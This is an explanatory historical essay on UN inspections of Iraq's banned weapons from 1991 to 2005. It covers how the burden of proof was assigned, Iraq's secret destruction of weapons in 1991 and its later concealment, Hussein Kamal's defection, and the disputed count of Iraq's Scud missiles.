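# Iraq's missing weapons, 1991–2005: why inspectors could not certify that nothing was hidden

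## What Iraq had to prove, and who judged it

From 1991 to 2003 the United Nations tried to establish whether Iraq still had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or ballistic missiles that could fly further than 150 kilometres. Iraq had used chemical weapons and long-range missiles extensively in its war with Iran between 1980 and 1988. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990. By January 1991 it held a large arsenal of chemical and biological weapons and missiles and was working towards a nuclear weapon, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by the UN inspection body UNMOVIC. A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991, and the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the cease-fire.

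In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had held back from the inspectors, and it kept no usable records of the destruction. From then on it had to persuade others that the weapons were gone. Two successive inspection bodies examined its account, but neither could certify, on evidence the doubting governments would accept, that no such weapons remained. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and the American-led teams that then searched the country found no stockpiles.

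### The five resolutions

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* ordered Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all its chemical and biological weapons, the related agents, components and factories, and every missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It also forbade Iraq to acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all these items. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the sites that Iraq declared and any others the commission chose. It made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that checks states' nuclear material, responsible for nuclear matters. The resolution allowed 45 days to draw up a plan of work and 45 more to complete it.

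The Council had cut off nearly all trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait, and it now used these sanctions to press Iraq to comply with its demands. It would review the ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which left it wide discretion. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Since any of the five permanent members can veto a Council decision, each could in effect keep that ban in place.

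Iraq sent in its first declarations on 18 April, and inspectors soon caught it moving prohibited equipment away from sites they wanted to see. The Council responded on 15 August 1991 with *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" and access to any place, record or vehicle. It also required Iraq to stop destroying weapons material without the inspectors' prior consent, but the secret destruction of that summer had already begun. On 11 October, the Council approved plans for long-term monitoring in *Security Council resolution 715 (1991)*, to make sure Iraq did not rebuild what it had given up. Iraq refused to accept those plans until November 1993, according to the chronology *Iraq* by the Arms Control Association, an American group that follows disarmament.

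Inspections continued, with many confrontations, until 1998. Iraq suspended cooperation that August, and the inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes. Apart from routine IAEA visits to a declared nuclear site, there were no inspections in Iraq for almost four years.

A year later, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, of 17 December 1999, gave the new body UNSCOM's duties, files and rights of access. The UN's *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999) records a vote of 11 to 0 with four abstentions, including China, France and Russia. Iraq rejected the resolution and refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors until September 2002, when it agreed to let them in under threat of invasion.

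On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441 (text reprinted in Arms Control Association, *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, 2002). The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it a "final opportunity to comply", and gave it thirty days to produce a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". False statements or omissions in it, together with any failure to cooperate fully, would count as a further breach for the Council to assess. The members did not agree on which violations would justify war.

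| Body | What it inspected | Who led it | When it worked in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | Chemical, biological and missile programmes | Rolf Ekeus; Richard Butler from July 1997 | 1991 to 16 December 1998 |
| IAEA | Nuclear programme | Hans Blix in 1991; Mohamed ElBaradei in 2002 | 1991 to 16 December 1998; 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003 |
| UNMOVIC | Chemical, biological and missile programmes | Hans Blix | 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003 |

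### Who carried the burden of proof

Iraq bore the burden of proof, so any question left open counted against it. UNSCOM set out the arrangement in its last full report, of January 1999, which the ambassadors of Slovenia and the Netherlands circulated with their *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Iraq was to disclose everything, the commission was to verify the disclosures, and the prohibited items were then to be destroyed under international supervision. The Security Council judged the result. The inspectors reported to it and could not end the sanctions themselves.

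In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof, arguing that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had prohibited items or declare that Iraq had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled access to the most basic information, so reversing the burden would carry a high risk of serious error. Iraq's record made the refusal easier to defend. It had denied for four years that it had a biological weapons programme, and it had repeatedly told inspectors that certain documents no longer existed, but the documents later turned up.

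The rule has a weakness, however. A government that truthfully says it has destroyed its weapons and burned the paperwork has little left to hand over, so it looks much like a government that is hiding both. UNSCOM did not believe that Iraq was in this position. It held in 1999 that relevant documents still existed and were the best hope of completing the account of Iraq's weapons.

UNMOVIC kept the same division of responsibility. For the years without inspectors, it wrote, the onus was "clearly on Iraq" to supply information or find some other way of giving the inspectors confidence. It added that its own staff would also look for evidence themselves by going to suppliers, studying aerial images and analysing samples.

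### How much evidence was enough

The burden of proof determines who must persuade, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be, such as beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal court. The Council never set a standard of proof for Iraq's disarmament. Resolution 687 required that "all" the prohibited weapons be eliminated and that the Council agree this was complete, but it did not describe the evidence members should need before agreeing. Later resolutions required disclosure that was "full, final and complete" or "accurate, full, and complete", but did not explain how anyone would know whether Iraq had disclosed everything. In 1999 the Council referred to a "governing standard of Iraqi compliance", but the phrase referred to the demands of 1991.

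UNSCOM had to work without such a rule. Its report uses the terms "acceptable confidence" and "satisfactorily" resolved, with no threshold for either. In June 1998 UNSCOM had given the Council and Iraq a list of priority issues, but it explained that settling all of them would still not fully account for what Resolution 687 covered. If Iraq failed to settle them, the lesser issues would become more important. Whether anyone would ever take up those lesser issues was an "open question".

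This weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate, and so did American policy. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association took this as a clear hint that sanctions would stay while Saddam Hussein ruled, and judged that it removed Iraq's only inducement to cooperate. In its coverage of the 1999 negotiations, the association reported a related complaint from China's representative, Qin Huasun, that Iraq needed to "see the light at the end of the tunnel".

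With Resolution 1284, the Council tried to clarify what Iraq had to do. Under it, UNMOVIC and the IAEA each had to list the "key remaining disarmament tasks" within sixty days of both having started work, and what Iraq had to do for each task was to be "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC's staff understood this as protecting Iraq against any "moving of the goalposts", meaning new demands for evidence once Iraq had met the first ones. If both bodies reported that Iraq had "cooperated in all respects" for 120 days after the monitoring system was fully running, the Council intended to suspend the civilian trade bans for renewable periods of 120 days. A single adverse report would end the suspension on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. The 1991 terms still applied to lifting the sanctions outright.

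Resolution 1284 only partly solved this problem. The Arms Control Association pointed out at the time, in *UN Resolution 1284*, that the Council had left both "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion. When UNMOVIC came to define the tasks, it could usually describe an open issue easily but often found it hard to list every way Iraq might close it. Its draft programme, which the Acronym Institute reprinted in *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament?* (2003), therefore warned that the suggested actions might not be exhaustive. It also warned that there could be disarmament issues that nobody outside Iraq knew about, and that the list might grow, with the Council's approval, if any came to light.

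UNMOVIC had no time to try the scheme out. It gave Council members its draft on 17 March 2003, the day the UN ordered the inspectors out of Iraq. Blix presented it on 19 March, the day the invasion began, and remarked that it seemed to have only limited practical relevance.

### Declarations, balances and gaps

A declaration is incorrect if something it lists is wrong, such as a quantity or a date, and incomplete if it leaves something out. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed place and counting. Completeness is harder to test because the declaration gives no location for an omitted item.

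The main tool for both is the material balance, an account that sets what a country imported or made against what it used, destroyed or still holds. In an invented example, a country declares that it bought 100 bombs, dropped 60 in a war and blew up the other 40 in a pit. Inspectors find the sale of all 100 in the seller's books. They accept the wartime figure, which they have no way to check. In the pit they identify the remains of 28 bombs. That leaves 100 − 60 − 28 = 12 bombs "unaccounted for".

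The term means that the 12 bombs are missing from the account, not that they exist. Perhaps the explosion left scraps too small to identify, the air force dropped 72 bombs and recorded 60, or somebody hid a dozen. The gap is 12 in each case. If an air force log turned up showing only 50 bombs dropped, the gap would rise to 22, although nobody had found a bomb. If instead the log confirmed the 60 and the pit yielded all 40, the gap would be zero. But if a second seller had supplied 20 more bombs that the country left out of its declaration, those bombs would still exist, even though every line of the declaration was correct.

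Until 1995 UNSCOM reported several favourable conclusions to the Council that assumed Iraq's declarations were true. It had to revise them after a defection brought a large cache of documents to light. The balances in UNSCOM's 1999 report still often began from totals that Iraq had declared and UNSCOM had not always verified. It drew up no balance for biological weapons because it had "no firm basis for either side" of one.

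### Three lists of open questions

Three documents record what the inspectors and the Council's advisers regarded as unresolved, and later arguments about Iraq's "missing" weapons draw heavily on them.

Butler sent UNSCOM's report (S/1999/94) to the Council on 25 January 1999. It consists of a statement of method, the priority issues, and four annexes, on missiles, chemical weapons, biological weapons and Iraqi obstruction. The priority issues concern weapons unaccounted for in the balances. UNSCOM set aside questions about research and production capacity, reasoning that these would matter less once the weapons were accounted for.

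The second document, the Amorim report, came from a panel that the Council appointed in early 1999, amid allegations that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for itself. The Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim chaired the panel. At the end of March it concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", though important elements remained unresolved. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the panel advised concentrating on a few key issues and relying on a reinforced monitoring system, which should if anything be more intrusive than the old one. It also warned that the risk of Iraq rebuilding its programmes would grow the longer inspectors stayed away.

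UNMOVIC used both reports as the starting point for its working document of 6 March 2003. Its analysts had reviewed the archives, added newer declarations, inspection results, satellite images and intelligence, and built a database of about a million entries. They identified about 100 unresolved issues and grouped them into 29 clusters covering missiles, munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. Each cluster gives the background with Iraq's statements, UNSCOM's earlier findings, UNMOVIC's assessment and, last, what Iraq could do to settle the matter. UNMOVIC noted that an issue might be open because convincing evidence was lacking "or, in a few cases, because of evidence that conflicts with Iraq's account", so the list of open issues was not a list of suspected weapons.

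UNMOVIC chose the twelve key tasks of its draft programme from these clusters. It ranked them mainly by how dangerous an item would be "should it exist", a test that does not depend on how likely the item was to exist.

### Whether a search could prove absence

None of the inspecting bodies claimed it could reach certainty. The IAEA had the clearest picture of its own area and considered that no nuclear disarmament issue was still open in December 1998. Even so, it cautioned in 1999 that it could not verify with absolute certainty that Iraq had no prohibited nuclear material, because such material could be hidden. The Amorim panel called absolute certainty unattainable. They all expected some residual uncertainty, meaning doubt that remains after every feasible check.

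UNMOVIC gave the fullest account of why inspectors could not certify that nothing was hidden. In 1991 Iraq had declared chemical weapons and missiles, and inspectors could question and cross-check those declarations, which often led them to undeclared items. For the years after 1998 Iraq declared nothing, so inspectors had no stocks or factories to start from and had to "verify the absence" of any new or retained weapons.

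How strongly a search that finds nothing suggests that nothing is hidden depends on its detection probability, the chance that it would have found the item had it been there. UNMOVIC gave no figures for this probability but ranked the targets by how hard they would be to find. Large plants would be easy to spot, though Iraq might pass them off as civilian, as it had done with its main biological weapons plant until 1995. Underground sites were harder. Inspectors had visited the reported locations they could identify, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, and had found nothing of special interest, but they might have missed a hidden entrance. Mobile laboratories were the hardest to find, because thousands of trucks could have carried them and Iraq could have taken them apart before the inspectors arrived.

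UNMOVIC asked for private interviews, employment records, suppliers' names and a system of road and rail checks. It wrote that these measures might not bring "full certainty" but, together with extensive inspections, would raise confidence that Iraq's account had no significant gaps. Long-term monitoring might compensate for issues that proved impossible to resolve.

It also said that a government that still had prohibited missiles could hand them over, and inspectors could verify their destruction within days or weeks. Showing that an item did not exist was likely to be slower, it said, because this could require documents, sample analyses and interviews. UNMOVIC estimated that, with active Iraqi cooperation, the whole programme would need "months rather than weeks or years", while the IAEA wanted Iraq to complete its remaining nuclear tasks within two to three months.

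## The secret destruction of 1991 and the years of concealment

By 2003 Iraq could supply few of the documents and only part of the physical evidence that UNMOVIC wanted, largely because of decisions its leaders had made over a few months in 1991.

### Declaring only what others knew

In April 1991 Iraqi officials disagreed about how much to put in their first declarations. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) reconstructed the argument in a public seminar, *Cheaters Dilemma*, from papers she had collected from Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. The weapons scientists wanted to declare everything because thousands of people had worked in the programmes, many of the plants were easy to identify, and the inspectors would have the right to go anywhere. Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the military industries, decided that Iraq would declare only what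 it believed foreign governments already knew and would answer questions as narrowly as it could. Kamal told Jafar D. Jafar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, to write about nothing "except the activities that are known already", according to the book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*.

Kamal acted with other senior officials. UNSCOM later reported that the Iraqi presidency had collected reports on the weapons the army still had. A high-level committee that included Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz then decided to give the inspectors only some of the prohibited ones, according to the passage reproduced in *The Jan 25 UNSCOM Report*.

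Foreign governments knew about the chemical weapons and the missiles from the war with Iran, so Iraq declared part of its stock of each. They knew much less about the biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and Iraq denied having either. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, recalled that to support the denials he stripped his laboratory at Rashdiya to the studs, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica free of detectable uranium. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up such cover stories for months.

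Saddam assumed that the inspectors would visit a few times, as IAEA inspectors had done before the war, certify that the weapons were gone and leave, according to a 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal.

### The order of July 1991

The plan began to fail in June, when inspectors caught Iraq removing equipment from two sites. The IAEA later recovered the equipment. Hans Blix and Rolf Ekeus, the heads of the two inspecting bodies, went to Baghdad at the end of the month to demand compliance. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme, then admitted to one within days.

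Iraq still held thousands of chemical weapons and some biological weapons that it had not declared. Handing them over would have proved that the April declarations were false, and keeping them risked another discovery. In early July Kamal ordered their destruction. According to UNMOVIC's summary of Iraq's account, the order covered bombs and warheads filled with chemical and biological agents, bulk agents and their ingredients, missiles, launchers and other equipment.

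Iraq later said that it had kept the weapons for about two months because its existence was under threat, and had then removed items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". It denied intending to mislead the inspectors. However, the report enclosed in UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) records that Iraq acknowledged limiting its disclosures in 1991 in order to keep substantial prohibited weapons, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. Several Iraqi officials also said, independently of one another, that they had feared an attack if they disclosed weapons nobody knew about.

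Iraq destroyed records for the same reason it destroyed undeclared items. It had declared less than it owned, and destroying the rest could make the declaration true after the fact. A 2004 CIA review described this as an attempt to make false assertions "correct in a legalistic sense". The attempt could work only if no trace of the undeclared items survived, including paperwork. The same review, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, found that Iraq had destroyed most of these items together with records that could have confirmed their destruction.

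Iraqi crews blew weapons up, burned them, melted them down or poured the chemicals into the ground. Iraq admitted this to UNSCOM only in March 1992. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment*, Iraq said it had no documents to support its account because the work had been secret, and it asked the inspectors to accept its word. UNSCOM never accepted that no records existed. *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, a record of a meeting in Baghdad, shows that in August 1998 UNSCOM was still asking for the directive of June and July 1991 that specified what to destroy and what to keep.

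By its own account, Iraq secretly destroyed its entire biological arsenal. It had made 1,550 R-400s, aerial bombs that could carry chemical or biological agents, and it destroyed more than 1,000 of them, or about two-thirds. Iraq handed over some of its other chemical weapons and long-range missiles and destroyed the rest itself. These shares are uncertain because they rest on Iraq's own totals.

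Inspectors who excavated the destruction sites found considerable evidence for Iraq's account, and some of its claims proved correct, but they also found that the destruction was incomplete and that Iraq had misrepresented it. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had hidden some items, such as tooling for making missiles, and that at least three missiles had survived the summer of 1991. After March 1992, Iraqis planted, moved and removed fragments at some of the sites. Iraq also said that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads at one time, but experts UNSCOM consulted judged that the remains contradicted this. If some warheads had survived past the declared date, missiles to carry them might have too.

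By destroying the weapons in secret, Iraq had removed the means of settling such doubts. Bomb fragments in a pit may not show when the bombs were blown up, and liquids left the inspectors even less evidence. UNMOVIC listed determining the quantities of agents, ingredients and missile fuel, and when they were destroyed, among UNSCOM's major problems.

### Denying the biological programme

Iraq treated its biological programme differently from the others, deciding to conceal that it had existed at all. It converted Al Hakam, the programme's main production plant, to civilian use to disguise its past. Iraq later said it had destroyed the biological weapons in 1991 along with the rest.

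By early 1995 UNSCOM had gathered overwhelming evidence of Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq was close to success on its missile and chemical files, which UNSCOM was ready that June to consider moving from investigation to routine monitoring. According to the James Martin Center, there was an implicit bargain that Aziz would supply facts about the biological work if UNSCOM's June report was favourable enough.

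Saddam's advisers had debated whether to admit the biological programme in a recorded meeting in May. Aziz wanted to admit it because Russia and France could not defend Iraq in the Council while so large a gap remained. Kamal thought it safer to say nothing about the weapons themselves. Iraq had hidden the biological programme in its chemical declarations, and he argued that a full admission would therefore reopen every file and keep sanctions in place permanently.

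As a compromise, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents on a large scale but denied putting them into weapons. Braut-Hegghammer called this denial ridiculous, since a state has little reason to make agents in such quantities and leave them in tanks. She attributed it to Iraqi fears that admitting to weapons would force Iraq to redo the accounting from the start.

### Kamal's defection and the farm

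Iraq then threatened to end all cooperation unless sanctions were eased by 31 August. Kamal fell out with other members of Saddam's family and fled to Jordan in the second week of August. Baghdad withdrew the deadline and invited Ekeus to visit, according to *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995), a report in the oil-industry newsletter MEES.

Iraq's leaders did not know what Kamal would reveal. By 14 August the head of the directorate that dealt with the inspectors had drawn up a list of the weapons work Kamal knew about, marking what Iraq had and had not declared. On 20 August, as inspectors were preparing to leave Iraq, officials led them to a chicken farm at Haidar, outside Baghdad, which the officials said belonged to Kamal's family. According to the IAEA, the farm buildings held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents on every category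 of weapon, along with tons of metal.

Iraq said that Kamal had hidden all this and blamed him for the whole concealment. *Sanctions with Inspectors* relates a contradictory account from Obeidi's memoir, in which officials gathered the papers from the weapons programmes after the defection, drove them to the farm and locked them in a henhouse. A security officer then hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA's review later described the handover as a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face.

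The trunks did not hold everything. The Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the 2003 war, cited aerial images of several shipping containers leaving the farm shortly before the inspectors arrived. It also noted "clearly defined gaps" in the records on production techniques and the armed forces' role. Iraq had given the inspectors a great deal of evidence about the weapons it had made before 1991 but very little about how it had got rid of them.

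### What Kamal told the inspectors

On the evening of 22 August, Kamal talked for about three hours in Amman with Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, who took the notes. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995) records his central claim: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself, that no biological weapons or missiles remained, and that the nuclear work had stopped.

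The searches after the invasion bore him out on the main point. At the time his statement settled nothing, and the notes show why.

Kamal was vague about details that inspectors could have used to check his account. Asked whether Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons before or after inspections began, he said it was after the first visits. When Smidovich objected that the inspectors had found no traces, Kamal said the work was finished before they came. He could not remember the details of the warheads. He also knew of no inventory prepared for Saddam of the prohibited weapons Iraq held in May 1991. Such an inventory would have given the inspectors a starting total.

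Kamal also said that Iraq had kept missile blueprints and moulds, as well as nuclear designs on microfiche. He said that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two Scud launchers in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme. When Smidovich asked why anyone would keep launchers after destroying the missiles, Kamal replied that it was the first step back to production. He added that staff in the military industries had taken papers home on orders, and he predicted "a new war of searches". Even inspectors who believed everything he said therefore had good reason to keep searching.

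Hussein Kamel's testimony was also hard to use in support of Iraq's account because he said that Iraq had filled bombs with the nerve agent VX at the end of its war with Iran. Iraq denied this then and was still denying it in 1999. Accepting his word on the destruction while rejecting it on VX would have needed some independent reason, which the destroyed records might have supplied. His order to destroy the weapons also showed only what he had told others to do, and UNSCOM already had signs that some of them had not done it.

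His defection also damaged the account he supported. During the following months Iraq admitted to bombs, missile warheads and spray tanks for biological agents, some of which UNSCOM had not suspected. Aziz told Saddam in November that the inspectors had proof of 200 biological bombs and that "we must prove that they have been destroyed". The inspectors could see that Iraq had deceived them for four years, and a general's assurance that the deception concerned only the past did little to restore their trust.

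The public did not learn what he had said about the destruction until early 2003, when *Newsweek* obtained the notes, according to *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, by the American media-criticism group FAIR. By then nobody could question him further, because he had returned to Iraq in 1996 and died violently soon afterwards.

### Searching for the concealment system

UNSCOM concluded from the farm that Iraq had needed people to move, store and guard so many hidden papers for four years, and that the same people might be guarding other things. In June 1996 it created a section at its New York headquarters to investigate concealment. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) describes how inspections came to resemble detective work, with more interviews of officials, searches for documents and forensic examination of computers.

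Iraq objected to UNSCOM's search for a concealment system. In *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, Al-Saadi (1998), an adviser to Iraq's presidency, found it ironic that the search had started after Iraq had discovered what Kamal and others were keeping, handed it over and issued clear orders to everyone involved. The CIA's review partly supports him, as it found that major concealment ended in 1995. Some hiding continued, however. Iraqis had removed 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons from their main plant before the inspectors first arrived, and kept moving them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. In July 1998 Iraq admitted that it had misled UNSCOM over the previous two years about how it had destroyed parts for its own missile engines.

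The search led to the men who protected Saddam. Kamal had named the Special Guards, and the Iraq Inquiry lists Iraq's General Intelligence service among the bodies that took part in the concealment. Inspectors who wanted to follow the documents had to enter the barracks, offices and residences on which his personal safety depended. In June 1996 Ekeus and Aziz agreed that UNSCOM could enter any facility if it respected Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. After that, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Iraq often declared places that the inspectors wanted to see "presidential areas" and closed them to foreigners. Iraq risked little by delaying a team for an hour or two while staff cleared a site, since the worst it expected was continued sanctions and very limited air strikes.

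The disputes grew sharper in the autumn of 1997, when Iraq announced conditions for the inspections on 29 October that UNSCOM (1998) called unacceptable. Iraq also refused to admit American inspectors, whom it accused of serving Washington, as *Canaries in the Cooling Tower* recounts. A memorandum of understanding in February 1998 set up special procedures for the presidential sites, and inspectors then made a first survey of them.

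Iraqi officials had suspected from the beginning that foreign intelligence services would use the inspections as cover or tap into the equipment that inspectors installed. UNSCOM's dependence on a few governments gave them grounds for suspicion. Its inspectors came mainly from national delegations and defence laboratories, and their governments kept paying them. Governments also provided surveillance aircraft, photo-interpreters, secure communications and lists of sites worth inspecting. Late in 1991 UNSCOM set up a unit to handle the sensitive information they passed on. UNSCOM could hardly have managed without this help, since images from two states had revealed movements of weapon parts and undeclared destruction sites.

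These arrangements gave the contributing states an opportunity to spy on Iraq for their own purposes, but that does not prove that they did. The allegation that the United States had done so was public by early 1999. The suspicion alone was enough to worry the Iraqi leadership, because any state that received details of a barracks or palace from an inspection could use them to choose a target.

On 3 August 1998 talks between Aziz and Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, failed, and two days later Iraq stopped all disarmament work. The Council unanimously called this a "totally unacceptable contravention" of Iraq's obligations, as UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission* notes. In mid-November Iraq gave way under threat of attack, but soon obstructed the inspectors again. Butler reported the lack of cooperation, the inspectors left, and air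 strikes followed in December. Iraq then announced that UNSCOM could not return, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999).

Shortly before the break, Saddam had told his advisers, in a meeting his staff recorded, that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands in three years and might need ten more years to meet the rest. He worried that even his advisers might suspect him of hiding weapons. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said.

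### Explaining Iraq's conduct

After his capture, Saddam conceded to his American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether the incomplete disclosures had also been a mistake, he called it a very good question and did not answer.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that the leadership was caught in a "cheater's dilemma", in which new revelations and continued denial both made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Every truthful admission also proved an earlier lie. Gudrun Harrer's study of the Iraqi case, quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives an example. If Iraq had admitted having a machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten, they would have asked what else it had left out. So, with few exceptions, officials admitted only what the inspectors would have found anyway, and this ruined their credibility.

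This pattern alone cannot settle the matter, because a government that still had weapons would also admit only what others could prove. There is better evidence from inside the regime. In August 1991, weeks after Kamal's order, Saddam told his advisers in private that "I have given them everything", listing missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and complained that he had received nothing in return. The papers Iraq hid also often concerned the past. For example, it withheld records of its Scud propellant because they would have shown that it had made one of the ingredients itself before 1991. Kamal's defection is the nearest thing to a test, because Iraq's leaders assumed that the inspectors would hear his secrets anyway and then disclosed what he knew.

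The dilemma explains the first months less well. Obeidi recalled that after the war Saddam ordered work on centrifuges to resume, and that at first he saw the cover-ups as a way to save the programme for later. By 1993 he thought they had become more of a reaction to foreign pressure. Kamal's launchers and blueprints suggest that some people still had a revival in mind in 1995. Most likely, Iraq began by hiding a capability and went on hiding the evidence after most of the capability had gone, while its behaviour looked much the same to outsiders throughout.

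Braut-Hegghammer adds a principal–agent problem, in which a leader depends on subordinates who have interests of their own. She found that ministers spent hours in early 2003 pleading with their staff to cooperate, and that employees had hidden centrifuge designs in their gardens to sell them or to wait for the regime to fall. Others feared Saddam's anger if they disclosed something new, even with permission. Most of her examples date from the last months before the invasion, so they are weaker evidence about the early 1990s. Iraq had also used a version of this explanation as an excuse in 1995, when it blamed Kamal for everything, which made it harder for outsiders to believe the real problem existed.

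*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts the cheater's dilemma but puts more of the blame on Iraq's opponents. A threat works only if the target believes that compliance will end the punishment, and Iraq's leaders came to doubt this. When they accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, they hoped for immediate relief from sanctions and got none. Ekeus later said that lifting sanctions was politically untenable for American leaders. Saddam described the choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. This explanation fits the break of 1998 well but, as the chapter acknowledges, does not explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002.

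Regime security explains why Iraq resisted most stubbornly at certain places. The security services had carried out much of the secret destruction, so a convincing account of it would have exposed them. They were also close to the biological programme, which had tested weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials. This helps to explain why Iraq never gave the true hiding places of at least half of its chemical and biological missile warheads, and why it fought over access to palaces. Fear of exposure and fear of reopened files would have led officials to act in the same way, and the record is rarely detailed enough to separate the two.

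Another explanation, popular after 2003, is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. UN inspectors suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq feared looking disarmed before its neighbours, and the investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion came to the same view. *Beware of Dog*, a student-journal article, supports this explanation mainly with Saddam's FBI interviews. Kamal also named Iran as Iraq's main worry when Smidovich asked him why Iraq had kept some missiles and chemical weapons. But he was talking about real weapons in 1991, and wanting to keep those is different from deciding to bluff after destroying them.

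The internal records give little support to the idea that Saddam was bluffing. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence for it in the captured documents. Early in 2002 Iraqi officials considered printing their old weapons declarations in the newspapers to rebut American and British charges. The objections Braut-Hegghammer read were mainly that this would break non-proliferation treaties, expose former suppliers and reveal details of missiles. Only the last concerned military security, and she did not find it central. Fear of Iran may have made Saddam more willing to tolerate ambiguity, but in the recordings he is trying to get sanctions lifted and failing to persuade people that he had disarmed. Some of his own senior officials did not believe him either.

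## Missiles and bombs: accounting for things that can be counted

Long-range missiles gave Iraq its best chance of proving that its weapons were gone. Its Scud-B missiles had serial numbers and came from one supplier, the Soviet Union, and blowing one up left heavy metal parts in the ground. Chemical and biological bombs were harder to count because Iraq had built many of them itself and revised its figures several times.

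### The Scud count

Iraq received its first Scud-Bs in 1974. The missile could fly up to 300 kilometres, and in 1987 Iraqi engineers modified it to fly about twice as far, which put Tehran within reach. They called the new version Al Hussein. In August 1991 Iraq declared that it had imported 819 Scuds for combat use, with an equal number of conventional warheads, 818 tonnes of fuel and 2,895 tonnes of oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn.

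Iraq said it had fired most of the missiles at Iran and others in tests and in the 1991 war. It had destroyed the rest, partly in front of inspectors and partly in secret. UNSCOM concluded that it could account for 817 of the 819, and its commissioners endorsed the finding in November 1997. The other two stayed on the list of complaints against Iraq. In December 2002, Reuters reported that two Scuds were among the items missing from Iraq's latest declaration, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

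### Why UNMOVIC reopened the missile file

Inspectors could count a missile as accounted for without having seen its wreckage. For the missiles Iraq had fired, UNSCOM had to rely on evidence of the launches, and some of it was weak. Iraq had said, for example, that it used 14 Scuds as flying targets in a project to intercept missiles, and some papers in its files supported this. In March 2003 UNMOVIC questioned whether Iraq would have used valuable weapons in this way, and noted that the available data confirmed only a very small number of the launches. It concluded that Iraq might have kept some of the missiles. UNMOVIC based this conclusion on a stricter judgment of an old entry in the accounts, and cited no sign that any of the 14 still existed.

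UNMOVIC also examined the warheads and propellant that a hidden missile force would need. About 50 conventional warheads, half imported and half made in Iraq, were missing from the remains of the weapons Iraq had destroyed in secret. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed more than 500 tonnes of propellant that only its prohibited missiles could use, but it produced no records. UNSCOM knew of two inventory diaries from the period and had asked for them, but Iraq said it did not have them and repeated this in January 2003. Iraq had argued in 1998 that the question no longer mattered because the fuel lasted only seven years and the oxidiser ten. UNMOVIC concluded that any surviving propellant would still be usable.

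The engines were even harder to account for, because Iraq had tried to build its own. It declared it had made 80 combustion chambers with nozzles, rejected 54 to 57 of them for poor quality, and later destroyed them so thoroughly that inspectors could not count the remains. It also received 35 turbo-pumps, which force propellant into the engine. Iraq said it had used 14 in tests and destroyed the others, but UNSCOM obtained proof that two pumps had reached Iraq six months after the tests in which it claimed to have used them.

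An Iraqi inventory of destroyed missiles referred to seven that Iraq had built itself and issued to the army. In 1997 Iraq said these were only training engines. UNSCOM found no remains of either the missiles or the engines. Adding these seven to the 14 targets and the two missing imports gives 23 missiles that Iraq might have kept, up from the two counted in 1997, although inspectors had not found any of them.

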